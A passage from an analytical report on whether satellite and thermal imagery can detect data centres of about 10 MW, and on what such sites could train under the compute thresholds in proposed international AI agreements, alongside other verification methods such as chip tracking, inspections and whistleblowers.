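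Far fewer buildings resemble very large data centres. If the 100 data centres were among only 1,000 similar buildings, the same test would find 95 of them and raise 9 false alarms, so 91 per cent of the buildings it flagged would be data centres. The test is more reliable here only because there are fewer similar buildings. At smaller sizes, where there are more of them, cooling equipment can become a poor way to identify data centres even when every fan is visible.

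A stricter test could make up for the extra buildings. For a flag to be right half the time among 100,000 buildings, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. It is unknown whether anyone could reach that rate for small sites. The 95 per cent detection rate is also optimistic. If the test found only 50 of the 100 data centres, which Clymer's four misses don't rule out, it would still raise 999 false alarms at the one-in-a-hundred rate.

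Checking for backup generators helps much less if many of the falsely flagged buildings have them too. Buildings with large cooling plants tend to need backup power, since hospitals have to keep running through a power cut and cold stores have stock to protect. Suppose 90 per cent of the data centres have a visible row of generators. If only 5 per cent of the falsely flagged buildings do, the check leaves 86 data centres and 50 false alarms, so a flag is right 63 per cent of the time. If half of the falsely flagged buildings have generators, about 500 false alarms remain and a flag is right 15 per cent of the time.

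At $300 and 15 minutes per building, checking all 1,094 would cost about $330,000 and take 270 hours. That expense is manageable, but a sharper image often doesn't settle what an ambiguous building is. The analyst needs a map that names the building to rule out a hospital, and if the building is an unmarked hall with four chillers, someone may have to find out who owns it and what it does with its electricity.

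### Lake Mariner and New Carlisle

Fluidstack's part of Lake Mariner, which Epoch AI lists at 16 MW of IT power, is one of the few published examples of a site close to the disputed size. Its image shows three apparently complete buildings, a fourth that is unfinished but has 17 cooling units on its roof, and the foundations of a fifth.

The power per building is unclear. If all three finished buildings share the 16 MW, each has about 5 MW, but if only one was running, it may have all 16 MW. Cooling for between 5 and 16 MW was therefore visible on an individual building, and Epoch AI could count the units at the unfinished one.

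If each of the 17 units is a 300-ton air-cooled chiller, together they could remove about 18 MW of heat, enough for about 15 MW of IT power. If they are as large as the chillers at Colossus 2, they could serve about 34 MW. The lower estimate is close to the 16 MW that Epoch AI lists, which would fit with only one building being in use at that stage. But the page doesn't specify the type of unit, so the agreement could be luck.

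Lake Mariner is therefore good evidence that equipment doesn't become invisible at around 10 MW. It is much weaker evidence that a search would find a site like this, because Epoch AI already knew what it was. The 16 MW building also stands among several similar ones, some still under construction, and Core42's two buildings are at Lake Mariner as well. An analyst who came across the place by chance would see a growing campus. The same 17 units would be much easier to dismiss at a single finished building on an industrial estate.

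A better test would mix dozens of single-building data centres, between 3 and 50 MW and with several types of cooling, with hospitals, cold stores and factories. Analysts would have to pick out the data centres without being told which they were. The results would show the size at which analysts start to miss data centres and how often they mistake other buildings for them, neither of which Clymer's sample can show.

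Amazon's New Carlisle campus has a hundred times the supposed limit in IT power but no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says that designs without a clear outdoor footprint are rare among modern AI data centres, and that its cooling model doesn't cover the standard Amazon building. An analyst could still recognise the campus from its size, its generators and its resemblance to other Amazon sites. A 10 MW building of the same design would be much smaller and have far fewer generators, so it might look no different from a warehouse. Even the largest sites with this type of cooling have no cooling signature, so there is no size at which it disappears.

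### Does 10 MW mark a sharp break?

The size at which the cooling signature disappears depends on the type of cooling, and there is a good case for a change near 10 MW only for cooling towers. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about the economics, builders stop choosing large towers on the ground somewhere between 10 and 5 MW. Below that, a site has either air-cooled chillers or a small tower like those on office roofs. Each builder has to choose one system or the other, but the size at which they switch would vary with climate, water supply and what they can get delivered, so the change would be gradual across many sites. A change between 5 and 10 MW is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

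Air-cooled chillers become less useful for identifying a data centre as sites get smaller, with no sharp change at 10 MW. A site with 30 MW of IT power would need between 15 and 34 of them, more than most buildings have. A 10 MW site would need 5 to 11, about as many as a very large hospital, and the one or two on the roof of a 1 MW site would not help identify it. Identification probably starts to become doubtful at a few tens of megawatts, and grows more so below that. The doubt starts at larger sizes in a city full of large buildings than in open country, where even five chillers beside a windowless hall would look unusual.

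Analysts recognise dry coolers by their large number of wide fans, so this signature probably stops being useful sooner as sites get smaller. A 100 MW site would still have about fifty fans, which could be confused with few things other than a power station or a large industrial plant. The five fans of a 10 MW site could be a factory's coolers or a short row of cooling towers.

Containers are easiest to detect in groups. A hundred identical modules with cooling and transformers, totalling 10 MW or more, are easy to notice, though they may be mining cryptocurrency. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 0.1 MW container has no noticeable external cooling, but their appendix describes a Vertiv module of this size with two to six indoor cooling units that release their heat through outdoor condensers. From above, these condensers look like the packaged air conditioning on 43 per cent of American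 commercial buildings.

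## Does thermal imaging find what ordinary images miss?

An ordinary image shows that a building has cooling equipment, but rarely whether the equipment is running. A thermal image can often show this at a site the analyst already knows about. It is much less likely to reveal an unknown site, especially one near 10 MW, because most of a data centre's heat leaves in a form that thermal cameras barely detect.

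### What a thermal camera measures

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and emits more as it gets warmer. A thermal sensor on a satellite measures this radiation, and software converts the measurement into a surface temperature. This is the temperature of the top layer of whatever faces the sky, such as a roof, a fan casing or a field. It is not a measure of how much heat the building gives off.

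A thermal image shows far less heat than a data centre releases, because the cooling equipment puts the heat into moving air. Thermal satellites use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent, since otherwise they couldn't detect the ground. A gas that absorbs little radiation at a given wavelength also emits little at that wavelength, so the warm air above a chiller hardly appears in the image. In a cooling tower, much of the heat leaves in water vapour, which releases it only when it condenses, often well away from the site.

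A rough calculation shows how little heat leaves as radiation. Suppose air-cooled chillers covering 300 square metres release 10 MW of heat, and their upper surfaces are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings. (A site with 10 MW of IT power gives off about 12 MW, but 10 keeps the arithmetic simple.) At ordinary outdoor temperatures, each square metre emits about 6 watts more for every extra degree:

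300 m² × 10 °C × 6 W/m² per °C = 18,000 W, or 18 kW

That is less than 0.2 per cent of the heat. The air carries away nearly all the rest.

A temperature difference of 10 °C is easy to measure, but an analyst can't convert it into megawatts without knowing how much air the fans move. A chiller with twice the airflow sheds twice the heat at the same temperature difference. Thermal images therefore don't replace the cooling model, but they can show which of the modelled units are running.

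Bare metal emits much less radiation than paint or concrete at the same temperature, so it can look colder than it is.

### Ten megawatts in large and small pixels

The free thermal images from Landsat, an American government satellite programme, have pixels about 100 metres wide, so each covers about a hectare. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, offers a resolution of 3.5 metres. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive says of the difference, "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." This overstates Landsat's ability to detect small data centres, since a building of 2,000 square metres fills only a fifth of a pixel.

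The table spreads the same 10 MW over larger and larger areas. The last column gives the average temperature rise if the 300 square metres of chillers are 10 °C warmer and nothing else changes.

| Area | Heat per square metre | Average temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| The chillers alone (300 m²) | about 33,000 W | 10 °C |
| One Landsat pixel (1 hectare) | 1,000 W | 0.3 °C |
| A square 500 m wide | 40 W | about 0.01 °C |
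| One square kilometre | 10 W | 0.003 °C |

A 10 MW data centre's heat, spread over a hectare, comes to about 1,000 watts per square metre, the same as midday sunshine on a clear day. Most of that heat goes into the air, whereas sunshine heats the ground directly, so the site is harder to detect with Landsat than the comparison suggests. The 0.3 °C in the last column is a more realistic guide to what one Landsat pixel would record, and the temperature difference between a pale roof and a dark car park can easily be larger.

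Spread over a square kilometre, even the data centre's total heat is only a hundredth as intense as midday sunshine. Concrete and asphalt that have been in the sun all day can release more heat than that after dark.

Night images help because the sun no longer heats the surroundings. On a summer afternoon a dark roof can reach 60 °C, and a cooling tower that releases air at 30 °C would appear as a cold spot even under heavy load. At midnight the same tower might be 15 °C warmer than the roof. Late night is better than early evening because roofs and roads have had longer to cool.

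Small pixels matter just as much. At 3.5 metres, the five to eleven chillers at a 10 MW site would cover roughly 11 to 26 pixels, and the one or two at a 1 MW site would cover two to five. A block of running chillers should therefore be visible on a cold night. A single large chiller is about three pixels long but less than one wide, so its temperature would blend with that of the roof beside it. The chiller's fans would be far too small to count, and the analyst would still need a sharp optical image to identify the warm object.

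### SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine

The best-known thermal satellite image of a data centre shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released the image, which has a resolution of 3.5 metres, in December 2025. The company says that rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards have distinct heat patterns that show which parts of the site are active.

Heat in a thermal image is more direct evidence of activity than parked cars or the coloured artefacts that moving fans leave in ordinary images. Transformers also lose a small share of the electricity passing through them as heat, so a warm transformer is evidence of load even where the cooling equipment is hard to see.

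The image is still a vendor's demonstration at a large site whose location was known. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a facility in Rockdale that consumes 700 MW. If that is the site, it is seventy times the size at issue here. SatVu's announcement doesn't compare the heat patterns with the operator's records, so outsiders can't tell how many units SatVu classified correctly. The site also mines cryptocurrency, and its heat pattern wouldn't distinguish it from a site full of AI chips.

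The image was probably old, too. SatVu's announcement describes "near-real-time activity", but the Space.com article says the picture most likely dates from 2023. eoPortal's *Satellite Vu* records that the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, failed that December after about six months in orbit. SatVu had no replacement in orbit when it published the image two years later.

### What HotSat-2 has added

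The replacement, HOTSAT-2, is now working. The World Meteorological Organization's satellite database entry, *HOTSAT-2*, gives a launch date of 30 March 2026 and lists the satellite as operational. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service on 29 June.

HotSat-2 crosses the equator at about noon and midnight local time. The midnight passes suit data centres well because they avoid the sun. At noon sunshine is strongest, and reflected sunlight can also distort readings in the mid-wave infrared, the band that HotSat-1 used. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared at any hour.

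HotSat-2's first published images show that it can detect industrial activity. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents images of two oil refineries and a gas plant. The satellite recorded heat at the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April, two days before the government announced that the refinery was producing fuel from domestic crude, which offers at least some outside confirmation. SatVu also says that the Gorgon gas plant in Australia, imaged at night, was running at 50 per cent of capacity, but gives no method or independent check for that figure.

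None of these early examples is a data centre, and neither are those in *SatVu's HotSat-2 Commercial Operations Begin* (Martin, 2026), an article from Seraphim, which has invested in SatVu. The article adds a synthetic-fuel complex in South Africa and the road network of Riyadh. Refineries have furnaces and flares at hundreds of degrees, whereas a data centre's cooling equipment is seldom more than a few tens of degrees warmer than the air. Success at a refinery is therefore weak evidence that thermal imaging would work on a row of chillers.

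SatVu has few satellites for the amount of land it would have to watch. It planned a second launch for 2026 and intends to have eight satellites eventually. A small fleet can revisit a list of suspected sites, but searching a whole country at 3.5-metre resolution, on clear nights only, would take far longer.

### Do data centres warm the land around them?

If data centres warmed the land for kilometres around, free thermal images with coarse pixels would be enough to find them, and even a small site might show up as a warm area far larger than its building. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether such widespread warming happens.

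Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, reported a strong effect in a preprint, a paper that other scientists hadn't yet reviewed. They used surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors for 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-metre squares. From a database of more than 11,000 data centres they kept the 8,472 that stood outside dense urban areas. After removing seasonal patterns and outliers, they compared each site with its own past:

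Warming = temperature in the opening month − average of the previous *k* months

With *k* set to 60 months (five years), the average rise was 2.07 °C, and rises at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The paper reports an average rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some effect out to 10 kilometres.

In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) doubts that waste heat caused the temperature rise. He says most of the sites were around 10 to 20 MW and older than the AI boom, although the preprint calls them "AI hyperscalers". Sites of that size give off relatively little heat, and operators power them up gradually, which doesn't fit an abrupt rise at opening.

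Simple arithmetic supports him. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres covers about 64 square kilometres. If ground emits 6 more watts per square metre when it is 1 °C warmer, keeping the whole circle 1 °C warmer would take about 380 MW, or 19 to 38 times what a site of 10 to 20 MW could supply. This counts only heat lost by radiation, and wind would carry away more.

The preprint's regional examples are even harder to explain by waste heat. It links data centres to an unusual warming of about 2 °C in Aragon, a Spanish region of about 47,700 square kilometres. Spreading just 1 watt per square metre over Aragon would take nearly 48 gigawatts of heat, roughly the output of fifty sites like Colossus 2.

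Concrete roofs and car parks probably explain some of the reported warming. Judge thinks they could explain all of it, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation. When Marinoni and colleagues compared the opening month with only the previous 12 months, the average rise was still 2.03 °C. Most sites would already have had their roofs and much of their paving during those 12 months, so the baseline should already have included the warming from concrete.

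The smallest rise, 0.3 °C, is also odd, because ordinary weather should have made at least a few of several thousand sites cooler than usual in their opening month. This suggests a problem in the data processing, though the paper doesn't give enough detail to identify it. In TecnoAndroid's *Data center e IA scaldano il suolo*, Marinoni defends the finding by saying that the pattern is systematic and not an anomaly at one plant, but an error in a method applied to every site would also be systematic.

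The second study appeared in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) summarises it for the journal's publisher. A team led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation examined 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. They compared these with control sites that had no new data centre, and analysed day and night separately.

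By day, the ground at the data centres became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the change directly over the buildings was negligible. Across a whole cluster several kilometres wide, the night-time warming was under 0.3 °C. At other sites, in dry and continental climates, night-time warming appeared during construction, before any servers were running. The team calculated that regional warming as large as the earlier study reported would need 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities can release.

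This design is much better suited to the question. Control sites help separate the effect of a data centre from weather and other changes in the area, and night readings exclude direct sunlight. Its main weakness is the small sample. According to HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a strongly partisan account, the best evidence comes from a single facility whose construction and operating periods were clearly separate. Twelve sites around one city also can't represent every climate or type of cooling. But the energy calculation doesn't depend on the sample, and it makes a 2 °C rise over many square kilometres very hard to attribute to servers.

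The Tokyo result suggests that an analyst is unlikely to find a 10 MW data centre by looking for a warm patch in coarse images, since even large data centres at known addresses barely changed the night-time temperature of the ground. Sharp images might still show hot equipment, because averaging the temperature over a whole site can hide a few warm chillers.

### Steady temperatures by day and night

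Another proposal is to compare day and night thermal images and look for a place that stays at a steady temperature. The reasoning is that a data centre runs around the clock, so it should keep giving off heat when offices close and fields cool down.

The temperature of cooling equipment usually changes over the day, even if the equipment gives off heat at a steady rate. A dry cooler or chiller has to be warmer than the air to shed heat, so its temperature tends to rise and fall with the air's. Suppose the air is 30 °C by day and 15 °C at night, and the running equipment stays 10 °C warmer. Its surface then falls from 40 to 25 °C, a swing of 15 °C. An idle metal box might reach 45 °C in the sun and cool to 13 °C at night, a swing of 32 °C. In this example, the running equipment's temperature varies less than the idle box's, but a pond that cooled from 22 to 20 °C would vary less than either.

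Operators may further complicate the comparison by slowing the fans on a cool night, which keeps the coils warmer, or by switching off the chillers and using dry coolers elsewhere on the site. The computers' load also varies, especially at sites that process users' requests.

The Tokyo study shows a more serious problem with the proposal. Daytime temperatures over the data centres fell by about 2 °C while night-time temperatures hardly changed, so the gap between them shrank. The proposal relies on that pattern, but here reflective roofs caused it, and a warehouse with the same roof would produce it too.

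Most of the useful information comes from the night image. In the example, the running equipment is 12 °C warmer than the idle box at night but 5 °C cooler by day, so a single image from late at night separates them well. A series of night images over several weeks, including weekends, could rule out an office or a factory that shuts down, but not a cold store, a hospital or a cryptocurrency mine, so these would still cause false alarms. Nobody appears to have published a test of the proposal on a mixed set of buildings.

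### The missing test near 10 MW

No one has published a test of whether sharp thermal images can detect data centres near 10 MW. The sites in the preprint by Marinoni and colleagues are about the right size, if Judge is correct. But the study used 500-metre squares, each 25 times the area of a Landsat pixel, and measured warming at known addresses. The vendors' images are much sharper, but they show much larger sites, such as the mine in Rockdale and the 50 MW unit that SynMax found cold.

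Based on the pixel calculations, HotSat-2 could probably show whether a 10 MW site's chillers were running on a clear, cold night. This would help an analyst who already suspected a building to tell whether it was a working data centre or one that was still empty. It would be less useful for telling a data centre from its neighbours, because the refrigeration equipment behind a large cold store would also be warm at midnight.

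Thermal imaging is most useful where ordinary images show little, as at Amazon's standard buildings. But these buildings are also difficult for a thermal camera, because their heat leaves as warm air. The air may warm parts of the roof or the exhaust hoods, and the transformers outside would be warm under load. If a night image showed this warmth, it could confirm that the building was drawing power, though any other heavy user of electricity would have warm transformers too.

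Any test of whether analysts can tell small data centres from similar buildings could also include midnight thermal images. The operators' electricity records would show which cooling units were running. Sharp enough images from HotSat-2 are already on sale, so the harder part would be persuading the operators to share their records.

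## What does a 10 MW limit mean for AI agreements?

Neither ordinary nor thermal satellite images are likely to reveal an unknown data centre of about 10 MW. How much this matters to an international agreement depends on what the chips inside such a site could do. The proposals that set numerical limits restrict the number of operations used to train a model, and some also restrict how fast a group of chips may calculate. Comparing a 10 MW site with these limits requires estimating how many chips it could power and how many operations those chips could perform.

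### How many chips can 10 MW run?

Epoch AI's estimates imply about 840 H100-equivalents per MW of IT power at Google's Omaha site and about 1,135 per MW at Meta's Eagle Mountain site (151,000 on 133 MW). With similar chips, 10 MW would run between 8,400 and 11,400 H100-equivalents. Among the largest sites in Epoch AI's database, the ratio ranges from about 790 per MW at Amazon's New Carlisle campus to about 1,240 at Abilene, so 10,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable round estimate for 10 MW of American hardware in late 2026.

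All these ratios use IT power. If the 10 MW were total facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave about 7 MW for the computers, and the site would hold about 7,000 H100-equivalents.

A site's average also doesn't show how fast chips are improving. Each building at Omaha has 79 MW of IT power, but the later ones have much more computing capacity. The table is based on the assumption that each rise in Epoch AI's estimate for the site comes entirely from the building that opened at that time.

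| Omaha building | Opening | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 5,100 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 6,100 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 14,100 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 38,500 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 50,800 |

The whole site is projected to average nearly 23,000 per 10 MW in 2028, but older chips lower this average. A small site that opened that year with only the newest chips might have twice as many. These are projections, and in May 2026 the land for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty.

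Chips in China currently provide less computing power per megawatt. Estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus imply about 4,800 H100-equivalents per 10 MW. Depending on its chips, a 10 MW site could therefore have from about 5,000 H100-equivalents today to about 50,000 in 2028. An undeclared data centre might be nearer the lower end if an agreement kept new chips out of it.

### How long would a training run take?

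The time needed to train a model follows from the number of chips and their speed:

Training time = operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical top speed that the chips reach in practice, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the top speed of an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, for calculations with 8-bit numbers. For 10,000 H100-equivalents, this gives:

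10,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = about 7.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about a day and a half, and one of 10²⁵ would take about 15 days.

Some well-known models fall between those sizes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. A 10 MW site could perform that many operations in six or seven days.

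A 10 MW site could not complete the largest training runs in a convenient time. The largest known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take two years to perform that many. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100,000, which would take about 73 days at the same utilisation.

Two years is too long to wait in a race between companies, because the computing used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. A government might be willing to wait that long if an agreement had stopped everyone else.

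The estimated training times would double if utilisation were 20 per cent, or if the developer trained with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed. With either change, a 10 MW site could still complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in only three days.

### Thresholds in the treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the eight set numerical thresholds:

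- Scher and colleagues, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would ban runs above 10²⁵.
- Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path*, would require a licence above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷.
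- Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, uses the same two figures as Miotti and colleagues.

The table compares these thresholds with what a 10 MW site could do with today's typical chips and with Omaha's projected average for 2028.

| Operations | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | Time on 23,000 H100-equivalents | What happens at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | Monitoring starts in the strictest proposal |
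| 10²⁴ | 1.5 days | 15 hours | Ban in the strictest proposal |
| 10²⁵ | 15 days | 6 days | Ban in one proposal, licence in two |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 years | 10 months | Training of Grok 4 |
| 10²⁷ | 4 years | 21 months | Ban in two proposals |

A single undeclared 10 MW site could therefore break the two lower bans within about two weeks. To break the bans at 10²⁷, it would have to run undiscovered for four years, or nearly two with the better chips, which would give inspectors and intelligence agencies much more time to find it.

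Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a group of chips. Speed is easier to compare with the size of a site because it doesn't depend on how long the chips run. At full speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is twice the cap that Miotti and colleagues propose (10¹⁹) but a fifth of Aguirre's (10²⁰).

At 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW, the lower cap corresponds to a site of about 5 MW and the higher one to about 50 MW. Both sizes double if the caps refer to 16-bit operations. Satellite images might help to enforce a limit at 50 MW. By 2028, though, a site could reach Aguirre's cap with 22 MW if it had the average computing power per MW projected for Omaha, or with about 10 MW if it had only the newest chips.

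A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used the same speed threshold as Aguirre. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it required cloud companies to report clusters that had fast networking and a speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. The order relied on the companies' own reports, and the paper finds that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check whether reported training figures are accurate or complete.

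Scher and colleagues propose the strictest limit, allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, about a six-hundredth of what a 10 MW site holds. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw roughly as much power as a few household ovens. A site that small has no cooling plant for a satellite to photograph. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would take about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which helps explain why the proposal allows them.

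### A limit that stays put while the thresholds fall

As chips and software improve, a 10 MW site becomes more dangerous but no easier to see. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years, and an agreement meant to prevent such models would have to lower its threshold to match.

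Two years of better training methods would cut the computing needed to train a given model to about a ninth. Chips are also improving, and Omaha's average computing per megawatt is due to rise by a factor of 2.7 over nearly the same period. If both trends held, a 10 MW site in 2028 could train a model that would take roughly 250 MW today.

That calculation multiplies a historical average by a projection, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate quoted by Scher and colleagues. They would restrict research on training methods for this reason, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend studying how much research bans could slow the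 threshold's fall.

Training thresholds are no longer enough once someone has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues point out that an agreement would then also have to control the use of finished models. A 10 MW site too small to train the model in a reasonable time could still run a great many copies of it.

### What researchers expect from satellites

Epoch AI is the most optimistic about finding large sites. It considers the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project somewhat inapt, because a modern AI project is "substantially harder" to keep secret. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene campus in July 2025, and "It's hard to hide the massive chillers" that protect billions of dollars' worth of hardware. This claim is about campuses like Abilene, which has about 80 times the IT power of a 10 MW site, and good evidence supports it at that size.

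Heim and Pilz were more sceptical in 2024, because satellite images show little about the number and type of chips. The Omaha figures support this view, since buildings 1 and 3 have the same estimated IT power but building 3 has almost three times the computing capacity. Even a perfect estimate of power would not explain that difference without information about the chips.

In its reply, the Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images can't show chips. It argues that they are still valuable as an independent check on construction, visible equipment and approximate capacity. It also suggests that an image of a hall's foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may show how many rows of racks the builder plans to install. This could narrow the estimate a little, but it requires a sharp image from the right few weeks and doesn't identify the chips. The Federation recommends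 satellite images as one element of verification for future agreements, but its study leaves out sites near 10 MW.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from ordinary ones, and they prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to relying on the detection of secret buildings. They say chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate, and few companies can make them. Another reason for their preference is that searching for buildings would work less well if computing were spread over many small or unusual sites.

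*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats satellite images as a supplement to six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor data traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The images are among its "less robust" mechanisms and would be most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. This limited role is consistent with what Heim, one of Baker's co-authors, argued with Pilz in 2024.

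These positions are compatible because Epoch AI is optimistic about finding sites of hundreds of megawatts, and none of the others would rely on images alone to find a 10 MW site. The remaining disagreement is about how much an agreement needs to search for buildings at all.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. The first two are done chip by chip, so they still work when sites get smaller, though they cost more. Finding undeclared chips becomes much harder. But if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to search for undeclared ones only once, when the agreement began.

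That would make the 10 MW limit less important, if the tracking worked and the first search was thorough. Scher and colleagues don't think an agreement could skip the search and rely on voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Both sides would also have to allow for hiding. The limit of about 10 MW applies to sites whose owners don't try to hide them. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody could fully rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4.

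Satellite images do have one advantage over most of the alternatives, which is that a state can collect them without the other side's permission.

### What other evidence could reveal a small site?

Chip-supply records are the most promising evidence, because they can track a chip equally well whether it ends up in a gigawatt campus or a single room. Very few companies can make the parts, so inspectors could monitor a handful of factories instead of searching a whole country. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

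Records are much less complete for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as a 10 MW site holds.

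The chip count of 20.2 million is itself an estimate, and the chips in a 10 MW site make up only about 0.05 per cent of it, so even a very accurate count could miss them. A register of individual serial numbers could do better, but even a correct entry may list a chip's owner without giving the chip's location.

**Electricity data** can reveal a data centre that looks like a warehouse. A data centre's load is high and nearly constant, while an office or shop uses much less after closing time. A steady 10 MW is unusual enough for a utility to notice, even if the building has no visible fans. But the method needs the utility's cooperation, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly flat loads. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records, as happened with Colossus 2. A 0.1 MW data centre is hard to pick out because millions of ordinary businesses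 each use at least as much electricity.

Permits can be more precise than any image. An air permit listed the cooling towers at Omaha, and plans for one of the data centres Amazon is building for Anthropic list 238 emergency diesel generators. But 404 Media notes that state and local laws vary and that not all construction information is public. Small sites also tend to need less paperwork. In the United States, major permitting requirements apply to facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and half a dozen rarely used generators are unlikely to emit that much. Permits are weakest as evidence when a government is breaking the agreement, because it controls its own records.

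**Inspections** could settle questions that satellite images leave open. An inspector inside a building can see whether it holds AI chips, count them and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Scher and Thiergart say such visits could start immediately, without new technology. But inspectors need access and have to know where to go. In the earlier example with 100,000 similar buildings, they would have to visit a thousand hospitals, cold stores and factories to find 95 data centres, and few governments would allow that. Inspections would work better with a short list of sites based on several kinds of evidence. An agreement could treat a state's refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

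A single **whistleblower** can reveal a site's location, purpose and chips, even if nobody can see its cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Small sites are harder to detect this way too, because fewer people could come forward. If the workforce shrank in proportion to power, a 10 MW project would need a few dozen construction workers instead of Abilene's 3,000. A real project would probably need more, but still far fewer than Abilene.

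Researchers may be a better source of information about secret projects than construction workers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI. A secret project would need some of these people no matter how small its building was. An agreement could protect those who report violations, and inspectors could interview others about their work, though a loyal team could lie convincingly.

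Koopmanschap and Barten expect several independent methods together to find more sites than any one alone. If three methods each had a 50 per cent chance of finding a site, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would find it would be 87.5 per cent. The failures are probably related, because a small site has less cooling equipment, a lower electricity bill, fewer permits and fewer employees. Chip tracking and interviews with researchers depend least on the size of the building, so they would add the most to satellite detection.
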